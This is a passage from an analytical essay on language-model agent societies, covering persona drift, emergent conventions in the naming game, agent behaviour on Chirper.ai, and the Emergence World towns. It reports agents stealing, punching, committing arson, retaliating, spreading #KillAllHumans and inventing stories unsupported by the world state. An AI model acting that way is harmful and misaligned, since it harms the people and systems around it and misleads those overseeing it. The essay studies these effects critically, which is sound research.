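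Wu and colleagues warn that researchers who don't check whether agents stay consistent may mistake inconsistency for an emergent social phenomenon. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) write more strongly that without stable agents "emergent patterns become artifacts of model inconsistency". That goes too far if it covers every change in a character, because people change through contact with others, and many simulations exist to study such change. But a falling number of arrests could result from either social influence or model inconsistency.

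There is good evidence that models return to their defaults. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play characters such as HAL 9000 in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. As the dialogues went on, the models' answers fitted the characters less well and became more like the answers they gave with no persona. The dialogues fitted well within the models' context windows, so the personas hadn't been cut off.

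Two extra runs would help explain why the guard in the merciful town became lenient. In the first, each character thinks and acts alone for as many model calls as it had in the original. If the guard still becomes lenient, the neighbours are not needed to explain the change. This run matters because most of the personality change that Zheng and colleagues measured in their budget experiment also occurred in agents who had nobody to talk to. The second run removes the personas. If that town is merciful from the first day, and the original town slowly comes to resemble it, persona loss becomes the more likely explanation.

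An author who compares the characters with their written personas only in the third week could also conclude that social life had changed a character that never matched its persona in the first place. The author therefore needs to check each character against its persona on the first day, before the characters have influenced one another, and repeat the same check at intervals.

### What a check should include

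Interviewing an agent is the easiest way to check its values, but an interview can miss changes in how the agent behaves. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had seven models play people with different levels of ADHD symptoms in 18-turn conversations. The characters filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms, and other models rated how strongly the symptoms showed in the characters' conversation. Between turns 6 and 18, the questionnaire scores hardly changed, but the other models' ratings fell by 3.5 points out of 36 for characters with strong symptoms and by 2.4 for those with moderate ones. A guard could likewise tell an interviewer every evening that honesty matters while becoming less honest in conversation.

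The author should also look at what characters do. In *THEATRON*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had four models trade shares over 102 trading days as overconfident, loss-averse or herd-following investors. The personas changed how the models traded, but didn't reliably produce a coherent strategy. Some agents appeared consistent only because they chose much the same action whatever the news. A guard who arrests everybody would look consistent in the same way, so the author could test the guard's judgement by staging one scene with a thief and another with an innocent customer, and repeating both each week.

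Sometimes a software fault makes an agent stop speaking as its assigned persona. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated a personal assistant named Paul that had begun to refer to Paul as somebody else. The program sent Paul's persona to the model when a session started but not when it resumed. When Fraile Navarro reproduced this fault, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong, compared with none of the 20 in which the program sent the persona every time.

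The fault was also easy to overlook, because some agents went back to chatting normally after the user corrected them. When asked who was speaking, only one of 18 such agents answered as Paul, while all 17 agents in the comparison group did. An author can catch the fault with little effort by having the program log whether each model call included the persona.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* compared several methods of correcting drift in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, with ratings every four turns. Resending the whole persona reduced drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. Instructions written for the behaviours that had slipped reduced it by 87%, though the monitor that wrote them received the character's scores on the same questionnaire items that the researchers used to measure success. Waiting for a monitor to detect drift worked no better than intervening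 on a fixed schedule.

The targets for those specific instructions came from the character's own behaviour at the first checkpoint. If the guard had been taking bribes from the beginning, this method would help keep the guard corrupt. The check on the first day therefore has to compare the character's behaviour with the authored persona, and later checks should do the same.

### From six conversations to several weeks

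An author planning a run of several weeks shouldn't assume that fewer than 7% of the characters will drift. Six conversations of about ten turns each come to about 60 turns, half of them the other speaker's. A character in a town can get through that many in a day or two.

Atif and colleagues' characters also kept meeting new people, whereas the baker and the guard may meet every morning. *SPASM* (2026), a study of dialogues between language models, hypothesizes that when one agent slips out of its role, the slip becomes part of the text the other agent responds to and can pull that agent in the same direction. In a town with lasting memory, the program could retrieve the guard's slip for the baker the next day, and the baker's reply could then reinforce it. This loop has much less chance to form when agents keep talking to strangers.

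Agents may lose their assigned personas faster when they work on tasks, as the inhabitants of a simulated town do for much of their time. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that personas faded more in dialogues about practical tasks than in interviews about the character. Summarising old memories may not restore the persona. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that compressing the history of long programming sessions didn't reliably reset drift, although it measured the model's ordinary assistant persona rather than an assigned character.

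Small daily risks add up. If a character has a 2% chance of a lasting change each day, the chance that it has changed after 21 days is 1 − 0.98²¹, or about 35%. This assumes the daily risk is constant, but it could rise as more neighbours change or fall if drift levels off.

The number of turns may matter less than their content. Paul's persona held in all 46 of Fraile Navarro's initial tests, which used repeated automated messages and included an exact replay of the conversation that had gone wrong. But Paul had only one user and no neighbours whose habits could influence the persona.

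## How conventions and factions form in agent populations

A simulated town can adopt a custom that nobody wrote, even while every character keeps its persona. How this happens is easier to see without personas, places or a plot, when the only thing left is agents who gain by agreeing with each other. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, set this up with the naming game, a standard model of how a population comes to share a word. The study, published in *Science Advances* in 2025, used language models from 2023 and 2024.

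### The naming game

The main version has 24 agents, all running on the same model. At each step the program picks two at random and asks each to choose a letter from a list of ten, which it shuffles every time. Both agents gain 100 points if their letters match and lose 50 if they differ. An agent's prompt lists its last five interactions, with both agents' letters and the points it won or lost, and gives its total score over those five. The prompt describes a single partner called Player 2 and never mentions a population, so no agent has a reason to seek agreement across the whole group.

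With all four models, the whole population nevertheless settled on one letter. Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did so by round 15, while those of Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Llama 3 populations also converged when the researchers raised the number of agents to 200 or let them choose from the entire alphabet.

In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Flint Ashery and colleagues measured how often Llama 3.1 chose each letter after a given history. With no history, it chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. After a match it nearly always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched to its partner's.

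Suppose four of the invented town's characters play. In round one the baker meets the guard and the miller meets the carter. The baker chooses Q and the guard chooses M, so each loses 50 points. The miller and the carter both choose M, so each gains 100. The baker's chance of choosing M next is now 95.1%, and the guard's chance of choosing Q is 99.5%. (If these two met again immediately, they would probably swap letters and fail to match again, but with 24 agents an immediate rematch is unlikely.) In round two the baker meets the miller, both choose M, and each gains 100. The guard meets the carter and chooses Q while the carter chooses M, so each loses 50.

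The table gives each character's chance of choosing M in round three. The last column uses the same history with Q and M swapped throughout, so the comparable figure there is the chance of choosing Q.

| Character | Round one (own letter, partner's) | Round two (own letter, partner's) | Chance of M next (%) | Chance of Q next, letters swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | Q, M | M, M | 100.0 | 99.6 |
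| Miller | M, M | M, M | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Guard | M, Q | Q, M | 84.8 | 45.1 |
| Carter | M, M | M, Q | 15.9 | 6.4 |
| Average | | | 75.2 | 62.5 |

If the model treated the letters alike, the last two columns would be identical. Most of the difference comes from the guard, who has failed with both letters and now leans towards M, whereas a guard with the mirror-image history would be close to undecided. Small differences like this accumulate because agents meet M slightly more often, so they win with it more often and repeat it, which makes M more common still.

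M became the convention in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2, and 26 of 40 with Claude. Chance could plausibly explain the Claude result. Agents choosing with an empty memory had shown no significant preference for either letter with any of the four models. An author who tests characters one at a time could therefore miss a custom that the group is almost certain to adopt.

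Instruction tuning, which Park and colleagues suspected of making Isabella too agreeable, doesn't seem to cause this bias. A version of Llama 3.1 without it also developed a bias, and did so by the second interaction.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

The researchers then tested how firmly a population holds to its convention. They gave every agent a memory containing only one letter, and introduced committed agents who always chose the other letter. With enough committed agents, the whole population switched to their letter. With fewer, both letters stayed in use, because the committed agents never switched.

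| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

A similar experiment with people put the threshold for overturning a convention at 25%. The models vary so much that this figure is of little use to a simulated town's author. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents, while overturning M with Llama 2 took a committed group of two thirds of the population. The figures for Llama 3 are hard to compare with the others, because its agents remembered three interactions instead of five and the researchers ran each test only three times. For the other models, a group counted as large enough if it succeeded within 30 rounds, so a smaller group might succeed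 in a town that runs for weeks.

A committed agent resembles a character whose persona stays fixed. The twenty priests in Project Sid, 4% of its population, come close to this, although they were spreading a new vocabulary and had no established religion to displace. An author could also try to protect a custom by writing a few such characters, but they might have to outnumber the newcomers by a wide margin if the model is biased towards the alternative.

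*Indirect tipping* (2026), a more recent study of the same kind of takeover, reports that as the population grows, the critical mass approaches the value predicted by a simple mathematical model. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), which simulates agents without language models, the threshold also depends on who meets whom. The naming game pairs agents at random, but in a town the baker may see the guard every morning and the carter once a week.

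An agent in the game also gains nothing by choosing the unpopular letter, whereas a thief gains a loaf by breaking the norm against theft. The thresholds are therefore weak evidence of how many thieves it would take to make theft acceptable.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise a different objection, that the models may have recognised a famous game from their training data and reproduced its known result. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the naming-game researchers accept that this could spoil some experiments but maintain that agents can still organise themselves in ways nobody has taught them. Recognition could well explain why the agents agree, since a model trained on texts about coordination games will have learned that players should match. It explains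 the bias less well, because those texts give no reason for a population to prefer M to Q. Biased agreement also appeared when Flint Ashery and colleagues replaced the letters with random six-character strings or rewrote the prompt.

### Choosing company on Chirper.ai

Random pairing gives subgroups little chance to form. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, studied agents that choose whom to follow on Chirper.ai, a social network similar to X whose users are all language-model agents. Most have a persona, which the site calls a backstory, and all have a memory of their past posts and actions. The researchers analysed seven million English posts that 32,000 agents wrote between April 2023 and May 2024.

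They first measured homophily, the tendency to connect with similar others. They compared agents by the average content of their posts, using the same measure of similarity that Smallville's program used for memories. Agents in the same cluster of the network were 1.22 times as similar as agents from different clusters. At the time of following, agents were already on average 1.91 times as similar to the accounts they followed as to other accounts, so the similarity within clusters was not just a result of connected agents growing alike.

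Social influence would make agents more alike after they connect, and the similarity between connected agents did rise about sixfold over a year, including among 4,805 agents who had no backstory. Meanwhile, agents' posts came to resemble their backstories less, even though the site included the backstory in every prompt.

Hashemi and Macy describe this as consistent with social influence but acknowledge that they can't establish the cause. If agents tend to unfollow accounts they have little in common with, mostly similar pairs will remain after a year. Agents who lose their personas and return to the model's default would also grow more alike, whether or not they followed each other. Tracking unconnected pairs over the same period would help separate these explanations. The researchers also trained a program to predict agents' attitudes. For attitude to humans, it scored 80 out of 100 from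 the backstory alone and 83 when it also had the neighbours' posts and opinions. For political leaning, the score rose from 64 to 69. Neighbours seem to matter, but knowing about them improves the predictions only modestly.

Some topics had little connection with the backstories. The hashtag #AIRights spread to 1,833 agents, and #KillAllHumans to 91, or about 0.3% of the population. The agent who started #AIRights had 71 followers, nearly twice the average, while the one who started #KillAllHumans had nine. Two cases are too few to show that popular agents set the agenda, and equal rights may have been the more appealing slogan.

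The researchers measured toxicity with Google's Perspective API, which scores a post's language from 0 to 1, and counted anything above 0.5 as toxic. About 31% of agents had published at least one such post. Most of the toxic material came from the many agents who posted a moderate amount of it, so banning the few worst offenders would have left most of it in place. Toxic agents also clustered together less than toxic people do. Chirper.ai scored 0.064 on a scale where 0 means that accounts connect without regard to toxicity and 1 means that they connect only with similarly toxic accounts. Two human networks scored 0.125 and 0.150.

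Three copies of GPT-4o mini, instructed to take liberal, conservative and moderate perspectives, voted on the political leaning of each post. By these votes, 1,678 agents were clearly liberal and 310 clearly conservative. Links between the two camps were 34% as common as chance would predict, compared with 53% in a human network. The agents also scored higher on an index of polarisation, at 0.78 against 0.33–0.42 for people. But on the same 0-to-1 scale of keeping to one's own group, the agents scored 0.13 and people 0.58. The measures may conflict partly because one camp is much larger than the other, and the polarisation index may be high because the researchers left out agents with no clear leaning.

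It is too early to call these camps factions. The study shows that agents wrote like those they followed and that many took a political side, but it didn't test whether members of a camp backed each other in disputes. In a town, an author could check this by recording who supports whom in each quarrel and whether the same agents keep siding with each other.

### Asking agents to consider the harm

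Hashemi and Macy also tried a reminder they call Chain of Social Thought, an instruction in the prompt to consider a post's harmful effects before deciding whether to publish it. They asked each of 500 agents with a history of toxic posts whether it would share one of those posts again. The half that received the reminder with the question were 43% less willing to share.

This is a promising result for such a simple measure, but the researchers recorded only what agents said they would do. They did not count toxic posts afterwards, so the reminder may have reduced them by much less than 43%, or not at all. An author could test this by adding the reminder to the prompts of half the characters and comparing what the two groups go on to say. Even if the reminder works, it cannot block a toxic post at runtime as a gate would.

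The reminder also makes it fairly obvious which answer the questioner wants. Models can often guess this without much help. For *The PIMMUR Principles*, researchers gave six recent models the instructions from published simulations and asked them to work out what each experiment was about. The models were right in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% for older models in an earlier pilot. The audit attributes the increase to the models' greater ability, although the pilot covered a different and much smaller set of papers.

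The risk depends on the type of simulation. The models recognised about 91% of experiments on public goods and shared resources, which resemble textbook games, but only 25% of open-ended agent societies. The lower rate is reassuring for anyone building a simulated town, though the audit included only ten open-ended societies. A model that can identify an experiment when asked also won't necessarily do so while playing a character.

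### Group effects that didn't survive a rerun

Better evidence comes from the five experiments that the audit's researchers reran. One was the fake-news study, in which deleting one instruction had greatly reduced belief in the story. Another, on friends and enemies, bears directly on factions. According to a theory from social psychology, a group of three is balanced if all three are friends, if two friends share an enemy, or if all three are enemies. The original experiment told agents who liked whom and asked them directly whether their next opinion of another agent would be positive or negative.

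In the researchers' reproduction of that set-up, 60.7% of groups were balanced, and agents often cited the theory in their reasoning. The researchers then gave the agents varied personas, removed the clues to the theory, and had them learn each other's loyalties through conversation. The share of balanced groups fell to 34.4%. An agent whose two friends were enemies typically remarked on the awkwardness and stayed friends with both. Conversation alone made almost no difference, so the fall came mainly from adding the personas and removing the clues.

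Other group effects weakened too. Agents were less likely to change their answers after hearing others' views in a discussion than after reading how many others had picked each answer. A message passed along a chain of agents lost its meaning faster after the researchers deleted an instruction to be as accurate as possible. The original pattern persisted in the fifth experiment, on how networks grow. A few agents ended up with far more friends than the rest, even when newcomers met others by talking to them and couldn't see who was popular.

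The researchers chose these studies partly because each had a suspected flaw, so the results don't show what share of all published findings would fail. *The PIMMUR Principles* also applies its standards only to claims about human society. It exempts studies of what AI agents do as a group, which is how the naming-game researchers describe their own work.

A faction created by one line in a prompt is still a faction, and the town's audience will see it. Its origin affects what the author can do about it. If the characters feud because the prompt labels them enemies, the author can delete the label, but deleting a line will do little if the feud has grown out of months of remembered slights.

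### Whether to let norms change

An author who can hold a norm in place must still decide whether to do so. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, argue that holding values in place can be dangerous. Their paper is about real people and their personal AI assistants. An assistant that has learned its user's past values may keep pulling the user back towards them as society's values change, which they call value lock-in.

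Their model for one user consists of two equations:

change in *V* = *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

change in *M* = *λ*(*V* − *M*)

*V* stands for the user's values, *M* for the assistant's picture of them, and *E* for the values that best suit current conditions. The strength of the assistant's pull is *α*, *w* is how quickly the user learns from those conditions, and *λ* is how quickly the assistant updates its picture. If *E* moves at a steady speed *v*, the user ends up following at a distance of

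*v*(*α* + *λ*) / (*λw*)

With the study's default values of 0.1 for *λ*, 0.05 for *w* and 0.002 for *v*, a user without an assistant trails by 0.04. An assistant with a pull of 0.1 doubles the gap to 0.08, and a pull of 0.5 raises it to 0.24. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend a pull that weakens when the user falls behind.

The conclusion depends on defining *E* as the best values to hold, so any delay counts as a loss. The researchers acknowledge that resisting society is sometimes morally necessary, but the equations have no term for a society that is getting worse. They also note that a strong pull provides consistency when conditions are stable or change slowly.

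In a fictional town, an author may want the lock-in that others warn about, where an agent keeps to the persona in its prompt while the norms around it change. In a crime drama, for example, the author may want a guard to change as little as possible as the neighbours come to accept and reward theft. If the prompt's influence weakened as the gap between the guard and the neighbours grew, it would do least to keep the guard in character when the pressure to abandon the persona was strongest.

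The equations help to show what kind of description would keep the guard in character, though they were not written for characters in a town and nobody has fitted them to one. If the program keeps rewriting the description from recent events, as Smallville's did in part, *M* follows the guard's conduct. The guard then changes as fast as the neighbours do, but with a delay. If the description never changes and the neighbours settle at some new *E*, the guard settles between the two. With *α* at 0.1 and *w* at 0.05, the guard ends up a third of the way from the persona to the neighbours' conduct. Even a permanent persona may therefore not be enough to preserve a norm that the author considers essential.

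Contact between neighbourhoods can also erase differences that the author wants to keep. Tomašev and colleagues show that strong social influence pulls groups with different values towards a common average. Suppose the baker's street and the miller's street have opposite customs, at +1 and −1, and each resident is influenced equally by their own street's custom and by the residents of the other street. In the simplest version of the model, with one character per street, the two characters settle at +⅓ and −⅓. Reducing contact between the streets would preserve more of the difference, but it might also split the town into two factions.

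If every norm were fixed, the town's agents couldn't adapt to events. After a flood destroys the harvest, a guard who still arrests hungry children for taking crumbs may be the tragic figure the author intended, or may just seem broken. The author could keep the guard's honesty fixed and let the agents decide what counts as theft during a famine. A researcher using the town to study how norms change would have to let both the guard's honesty and the definition of theft change.

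## Emergence World: five towns with the same rules

Emergence World ran for 15 days and gave language-model agents much more to do than the naming game or Chirper.ai did. In the spring of 2026, Akkil and colleagues at the company Emergence AI ran five copies of the same town with ten agents in each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran all ten agents in one town, and Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini each had a town of their own. The fifth town had a mix of agents running on all four models. The personas, places, starting resources, weather and news were the same everywhere, so any difference between the single-model towns should come from the model or from chance.

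Akkil and colleagues chose models that were cheap even in early 2026, because ten agents with more than 120 tools make many model calls in 15 days. They caution that the companies' best models might behave differently, and they have announced a second season with stronger ones, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. By November, the version of Grok they used had been retired.

### What an agent could do

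Agents act only by calling tools. About 30 tools are always available, including ones for walking, sending messages and planning. About 40 more appear when an agent's recent reasoning suggests they would be useful. Up to 50 others are available only in certain circumstances. For example, an agent has to be in the library to do research and at the police station to file a complaint.

Besides its record of relationships, each agent keeps a diary and can search a timestamped log of events that the program writes. It can also write core beliefs, which the prompt calls "soul" entries. These override everything else in the prompt, including the agent's authored role description.

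Agents lose energy all the time and die when it reaches zero. Recharging costs ComputeCredits, the town's currency, and each agent starts with three. To earn more, agents present their recent achievements at a monument called the Victory Arch, and the others vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give credits away or steal them.

When a proposal wins the required 70% of the vote, a hidden language-model agent called the Town Hall Administrator carries it out. Another hidden agent writes a daily newspaper about the town's decisions and conflicts.

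### Rules that nobody enforced

Akkil and colleagues list theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding as forbidden, and say agents encountered these rules in the prompt, the constitution and the tool descriptions. The texts they reproduce cover only some of these acts. The prompt calls violence criminal and theft illegal, but only the arson tool's description calls arson a crime. The constitution's five original articles deal with amendments, civic participation, contribution, identity and the currency, and ban none of the listed acts. None of the reproduced texts forbids lying or hoarding, so agents who lied may not have known of any rule against it.

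But some of the instructions encouraged agents to break the rules. Agents need influence as well as energy, and according to the prompt they can replenish it by punching or intimidating people, although violence is a crime. The arson tool's description reserves it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Anchor, the town's conflict mediator, has a persona that recommends "physical confrontations", so when it punched somebody, it was following one of the author's instructions while breaking another. The persona of Blackbox, an intelligence specialist, includes the advice to take what you can.

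Akkil and colleagues included the crime tools to create moral dilemmas. The program checked only that the agent was close enough to its victim or to the building. It could have blocked every punch, just as it blocked research outside the library, but the researchers wanted to find out whether agents could govern themselves without an outside authority. Only the residents could enforce laws, by voting for sanctions or refusing to deal with offenders.

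### Five outcomes

The crime totals in this table come from Akkil and colleagues' announcement of the study.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 32 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 12 | Moderate turnout, 55–85% in favour |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | The most votes, with much disagreement |
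| Grok | 0 | 183 | 0 | Few proposals before the town died |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | Proposals, but no votes |

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that its general character stayed the same, though the numbers varied. Their figures come from one representative run of each. (Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who later rebuilt the town, count only one run per model.)

In the Claude town, agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inaction and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Of the votes cast in the town, 98% were in favor, though DigiconAsia misreported this as the share of proposals approved. That rate is well above the 55–85% that Akkil and colleagues consider healthy, and the prompt had told agents not to vote for everything. The voting procedure may exaggerate the consensus, though. A proposer's vote counts automatically,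 so a proposal passes once six others support it, and the town recorded an average of 5.7 votes per proposal. If voting closed as soon as a proposal had enough support, the remaining three agents had little opportunity to object.

The sources disagree about how divided the mixed town was. Akkil and colleagues place its approval rate near 55%, the level below which they describe gridlock, but in their announcement they put it well within the healthy band. DigiconAsia reports that the town rejected 37% of its proposals. If that figure is also really a share of votes, approval was 63%, which would roughly fit both descriptions.

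The Grok town turned violent on its first evening. Blackbox punched Anchor, who punched back in the same minute. About an hour later Flora, the resource strategist, threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. Five of the ten agents had committed violations by the end of the day. In the Gemini town, the agents committed crimes at a nearly constant rate for all 15 days and told each other elaborate stories that had no basis in the world state. Akkil and colleagues call this storytelling shared hallucination.

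The paper's labels for the towns are less reliable than its counts. It defines collapse as fewer than half the agents remaining operational. The GPT-5-mini, mixed and Grok towns all meet that definition, but the paper applies the label only to Grok's. It calls the GPT-5-mini town dysfunctional, which it defines as requiring an intact population, even though every agent in that town died within a week.

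Akkil and colleagues use eleven indicators in all, and the towns rank differently on each. The mixed town did best on several, although only three of its agents survived. Every building there was visited by at least three agents, compared with 88% of buildings in the Claude town. Its residents published 360 blog and billboard posts, while the Claude town's published 249, and they also gave each other the most credits of any town.

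The mixed town was also the most unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.59, against 0.48 for the Claude town. The coefficient is 0 when everybody has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large population has everything. The researchers calculated it only for survivors, and the usual formula gives at most 0.67 for three agents, so one of the mixed town's three survivors must have held nearly all the credits.

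None of the indicators detects factions. The closest one counts the pairs of agents that declared a relationship, such as rival or best friend. Gemini's agents declared one for 43 of 90 possible pairs.

### Why the agents died

The Grok town's 183 crimes don't show that its agents killed one another, although Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, mentions the crimes and the town's extinction in the same sentence. The Gemini town had more than three times as many crimes without losing an agent, and every agent died in the GPT-5-mini town, which had only two crimes.

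Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied the logs before rebuilding the town for an experiment on enforcement. The deaths appear to have come from running out of energy, not from crime. Some agents died with credits they could have spent on recharging, even though their prompt included a warning in capital letters that they would die at zero energy and listed their energy level and credit balance every time they acted.

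Crime may have contributed indirectly to the deaths. A thief can take up to ten credits, which might leave the victim unable to recharge, and a burning building, which could be the victim's home, stays closed for four hours. Neither explains why an agent died with credits left, unless a fire closed its home when its energy was nearly gone. Hyland-Wood and colleagues made energy run out in six hours in their rebuilt town and describe its clock as five times faster, which implies that a fully charged agent in the original had about 30 hours before its energy ran out.

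They also found that crime gave the criminal nothing of value. Agents could gain influence by punching somebody, but that influence had no effect on anything. The finding seems too broad for theft, because thieves did receive the credits they stole. The ledger records, for example, that an agent called Anvil took five credits from another resident in the Gemini town. However, agents who let themselves die with credits unspent may not have had much use for stolen ones.

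Reporting a crime never led to consequences either, although the town had a police station and a complaint form, and the punching tool's description included a warning about possible consequences. Over 15 days, agents had ample opportunity to learn that the warning was not enforced, but nobody has tested whether they did. The Claude agents committed no crimes under the same unenforced warning.

At least one death may instead have resulted from a vote. Akkil and colleagues describe how Mira, a behaviour analyst, cast the deciding vote for her own removal, writing in her diary that this was the only act left to her that "preserves coherence". They don't name the town, but it was presumably Grok's or the mixed one, because in the runs they report, nobody died in the Claude or Gemini towns and the GPT-5-mini agents never voted. If it was the mixed town, the residents voted out one of their two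 worst offenders.

### Two agents and most of the crime

Akkil and colleagues break down the mixed town's violations by agent, with separate columns for thefts, arsons and other violations, which are presumably mostly punches. An agent's total is the sum of the three columns.

| Agent | Model | Other violations | Thefts | Arsons | Total | Share of the agent's actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
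| Flora | Gemini | 77 | 9 | 28 | 114 | 7.8 |
| Mira | Gemini | 66 | 11 | 25 | 102 | 3.1 |
| Blackbox | Grok | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1.4 |
| Horizon | GPT-5-mini | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Kade | Claude | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.07 |
| Anchor | Gemini | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Spark | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Anvil | Grok | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Genome | Grok | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lovely | Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
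| All | | 158 | 24 | 55 | 237 | |

Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 violations, or 91%. Their rates differ mainly because Mira took more than twice as many actions in total.

The total of 237 is well below the 352 crimes that DigiconAsia reported for the same town, or the "over 350" in heise's *Research simulation*. The higher number is in Akkil and colleagues' own announcement. Intimidation may explain part of the gap, because the project's public code repository lists it under its crime indicator, whereas the paper counts only punches, thefts and arsons. It can't be the whole explanation, because the paper's table doesn't exclude intimidation consistently. Kade's one violation in the first column was an act of intimidation.

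The table may also undercount arsons. It gives Flora 28, but in an appendix Akkil and colleagues put the number at 56, with 12 on the twelfth day alone. The larger figure is more consistent with Kade's accusation on the tenth day that Flora had burned 27 buildings, because another 12 would bring the total to at least 39. Adding the 28 missing arsons would raise the crime count from 237 to 265, which still leaves 87 crimes unexplained.

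Until somebody recounts the logs, the higher figure is better for comparing towns because it comes from the same chart as the 683 and the 183. The table is the only source for comparing agents within the mixed town. Its main result would still hold if Flora had set 28 more fires, because they would only increase the two agents' share.

### Did living together change them?

For each model, Akkil and colleagues compare how often its agents broke the rules in the mixed town and in the town where every agent ran on that model.

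| Model | Violations in its own town (% of actions) | Violations in the mixed town (% of actions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude | 0 | 0.04 |

They call this normative drift. On their account, Grok's agents became more peaceful because most of their neighbours were, and Claude's agents picked up some bad habits. They conclude that safety is a property of the whole population and its surroundings, so testing a model by itself is not enough. This conclusion is plausible and important for anyone who mixes models in one world, but the evidence for it is thin.

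There was only one mixed town, so by Zheng and colleagues' standard the right-hand column contains a single observation. It also rests on very few agents, with two each for Claude and GPT-5-mini and three each for Grok and Gemini. Blackbox committed nine of the ten violations by Grok-backed agents, so Grok's rate might have been quite different if Blackbox had happened to make one lasting enemy early on.

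A bigger problem is that Grok played different sets of characters in the two towns. It played all ten in its own town, but only Blackbox, Anvil and Genome in the mixed town, where Gemini played Anchor, whose persona recommends physical confrontations. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues later ran the characters on a newer version of Grok, Anchor committed most of the crimes. Giving Anchor to Gemini could therefore lower Grok's average even if no agent influenced another.

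That can't explain everything, since Kade, the risk researcher, also had a violation rate of 3.6% in the Grok town. It would be fairer to compare how Blackbox, Anvil and Genome behaved in the two towns, which the logs make possible. A new experiment could also run the mixed town several times, giving each model different characters each time.

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's violation rate depends on its model and not its role. The comparison of Kade across towns supports them, since Kade committed no violations when running on Claude in the Claude town. The pattern is weaker within the mixed town. Of its three Gemini agents, Flora had a violation rate of 7.8%, another had 3.1%, and Anchor had only 0.6% despite its persona. The model clearly made a difference, but something else made Flora more than ten times as likely as Anchor to break a rule.

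It is also unclear which norm the agents supposedly absorbed. Akkil and colleagues attribute Grok's improvement to a peaceful majority, but they describe the Claude agents in the same town as surrounded by a violent majority. Eight of the ten agents rarely broke the rules, so the majority was peaceful, and Claude's agents would have had to learn violence from the other two.

Crimes in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues treat this curve as the main support for their claim, and suggest that the agents either had reached some natural limit or had begun to restrain themselves. The deaths of seven of the ten agents are a simpler explanation. In the announcement, the curve levels off when they died, and three agents can be expected to commit fewer crimes than ten.

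#### Kade's revenge

Kade is the best evidence that a peaceful agent changed. In the Claude town, Kade took 1,826 actions without a violation. In the mixed town, Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole Flora's credits twice. Akkil and colleagues treat the episode as normative drift in a single agent.

Retaliation is a simpler description than a change in norms. Kade stole only from those who had done harm, and committed no other violations in its 4,122 actions. In the Claude town, nobody set fire to Kade's home, so Kade had nothing to avenge. A change in norms would be easier to believe if Kade had come to treat theft as normal, or if the other residents had begun to expect it.

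Chance could also explain why the Claude town had no violations. At a rate of three violations in 4,122 actions, 1,826 actions would produce 1.3 violations on average, with about a 26% chance of none. That calculation treats the violations as independent, but all three came from one quarrel, which makes a total of zero in the Claude town even less surprising.

An author could separate the effects of provocation from those of norms by adding a scripted arsonist to the Claude town. If Claude agents took revenge on the arsonist there too, provocation could explain what Kade did without the influence of a population of thieves. If they began to steal only after watching their neighbours steal from one another, normative drift would be the better explanation.

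Flora's own behaviour is closer to drift in the ordinary sense, because it changed over time. Flora burned three buildings on the fourth day and twelve on the twelfth. The persona is about taxes, bounties and lobbying, and although it suggests destabilising rivals, nothing in it calls for arson. The influence of other models' agents is an unlikely cause, because Gemini's agents were slightly less violent in the mixed town than in their own.

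Some residents did take notice. Lovely, the community anchor, published an analysis on the twelfth day, more than a week after Flora burned those first three buildings. The analysis used 2,110 logged actions to relate each agent's aggression to its scientific output, and Lovely made four predictions with probabilities. Lovely was acting somewhat like a monitor, but had no power to intervene. Lovely also built a brick monument to the agents who had died.

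### A town without crime, but with fraud

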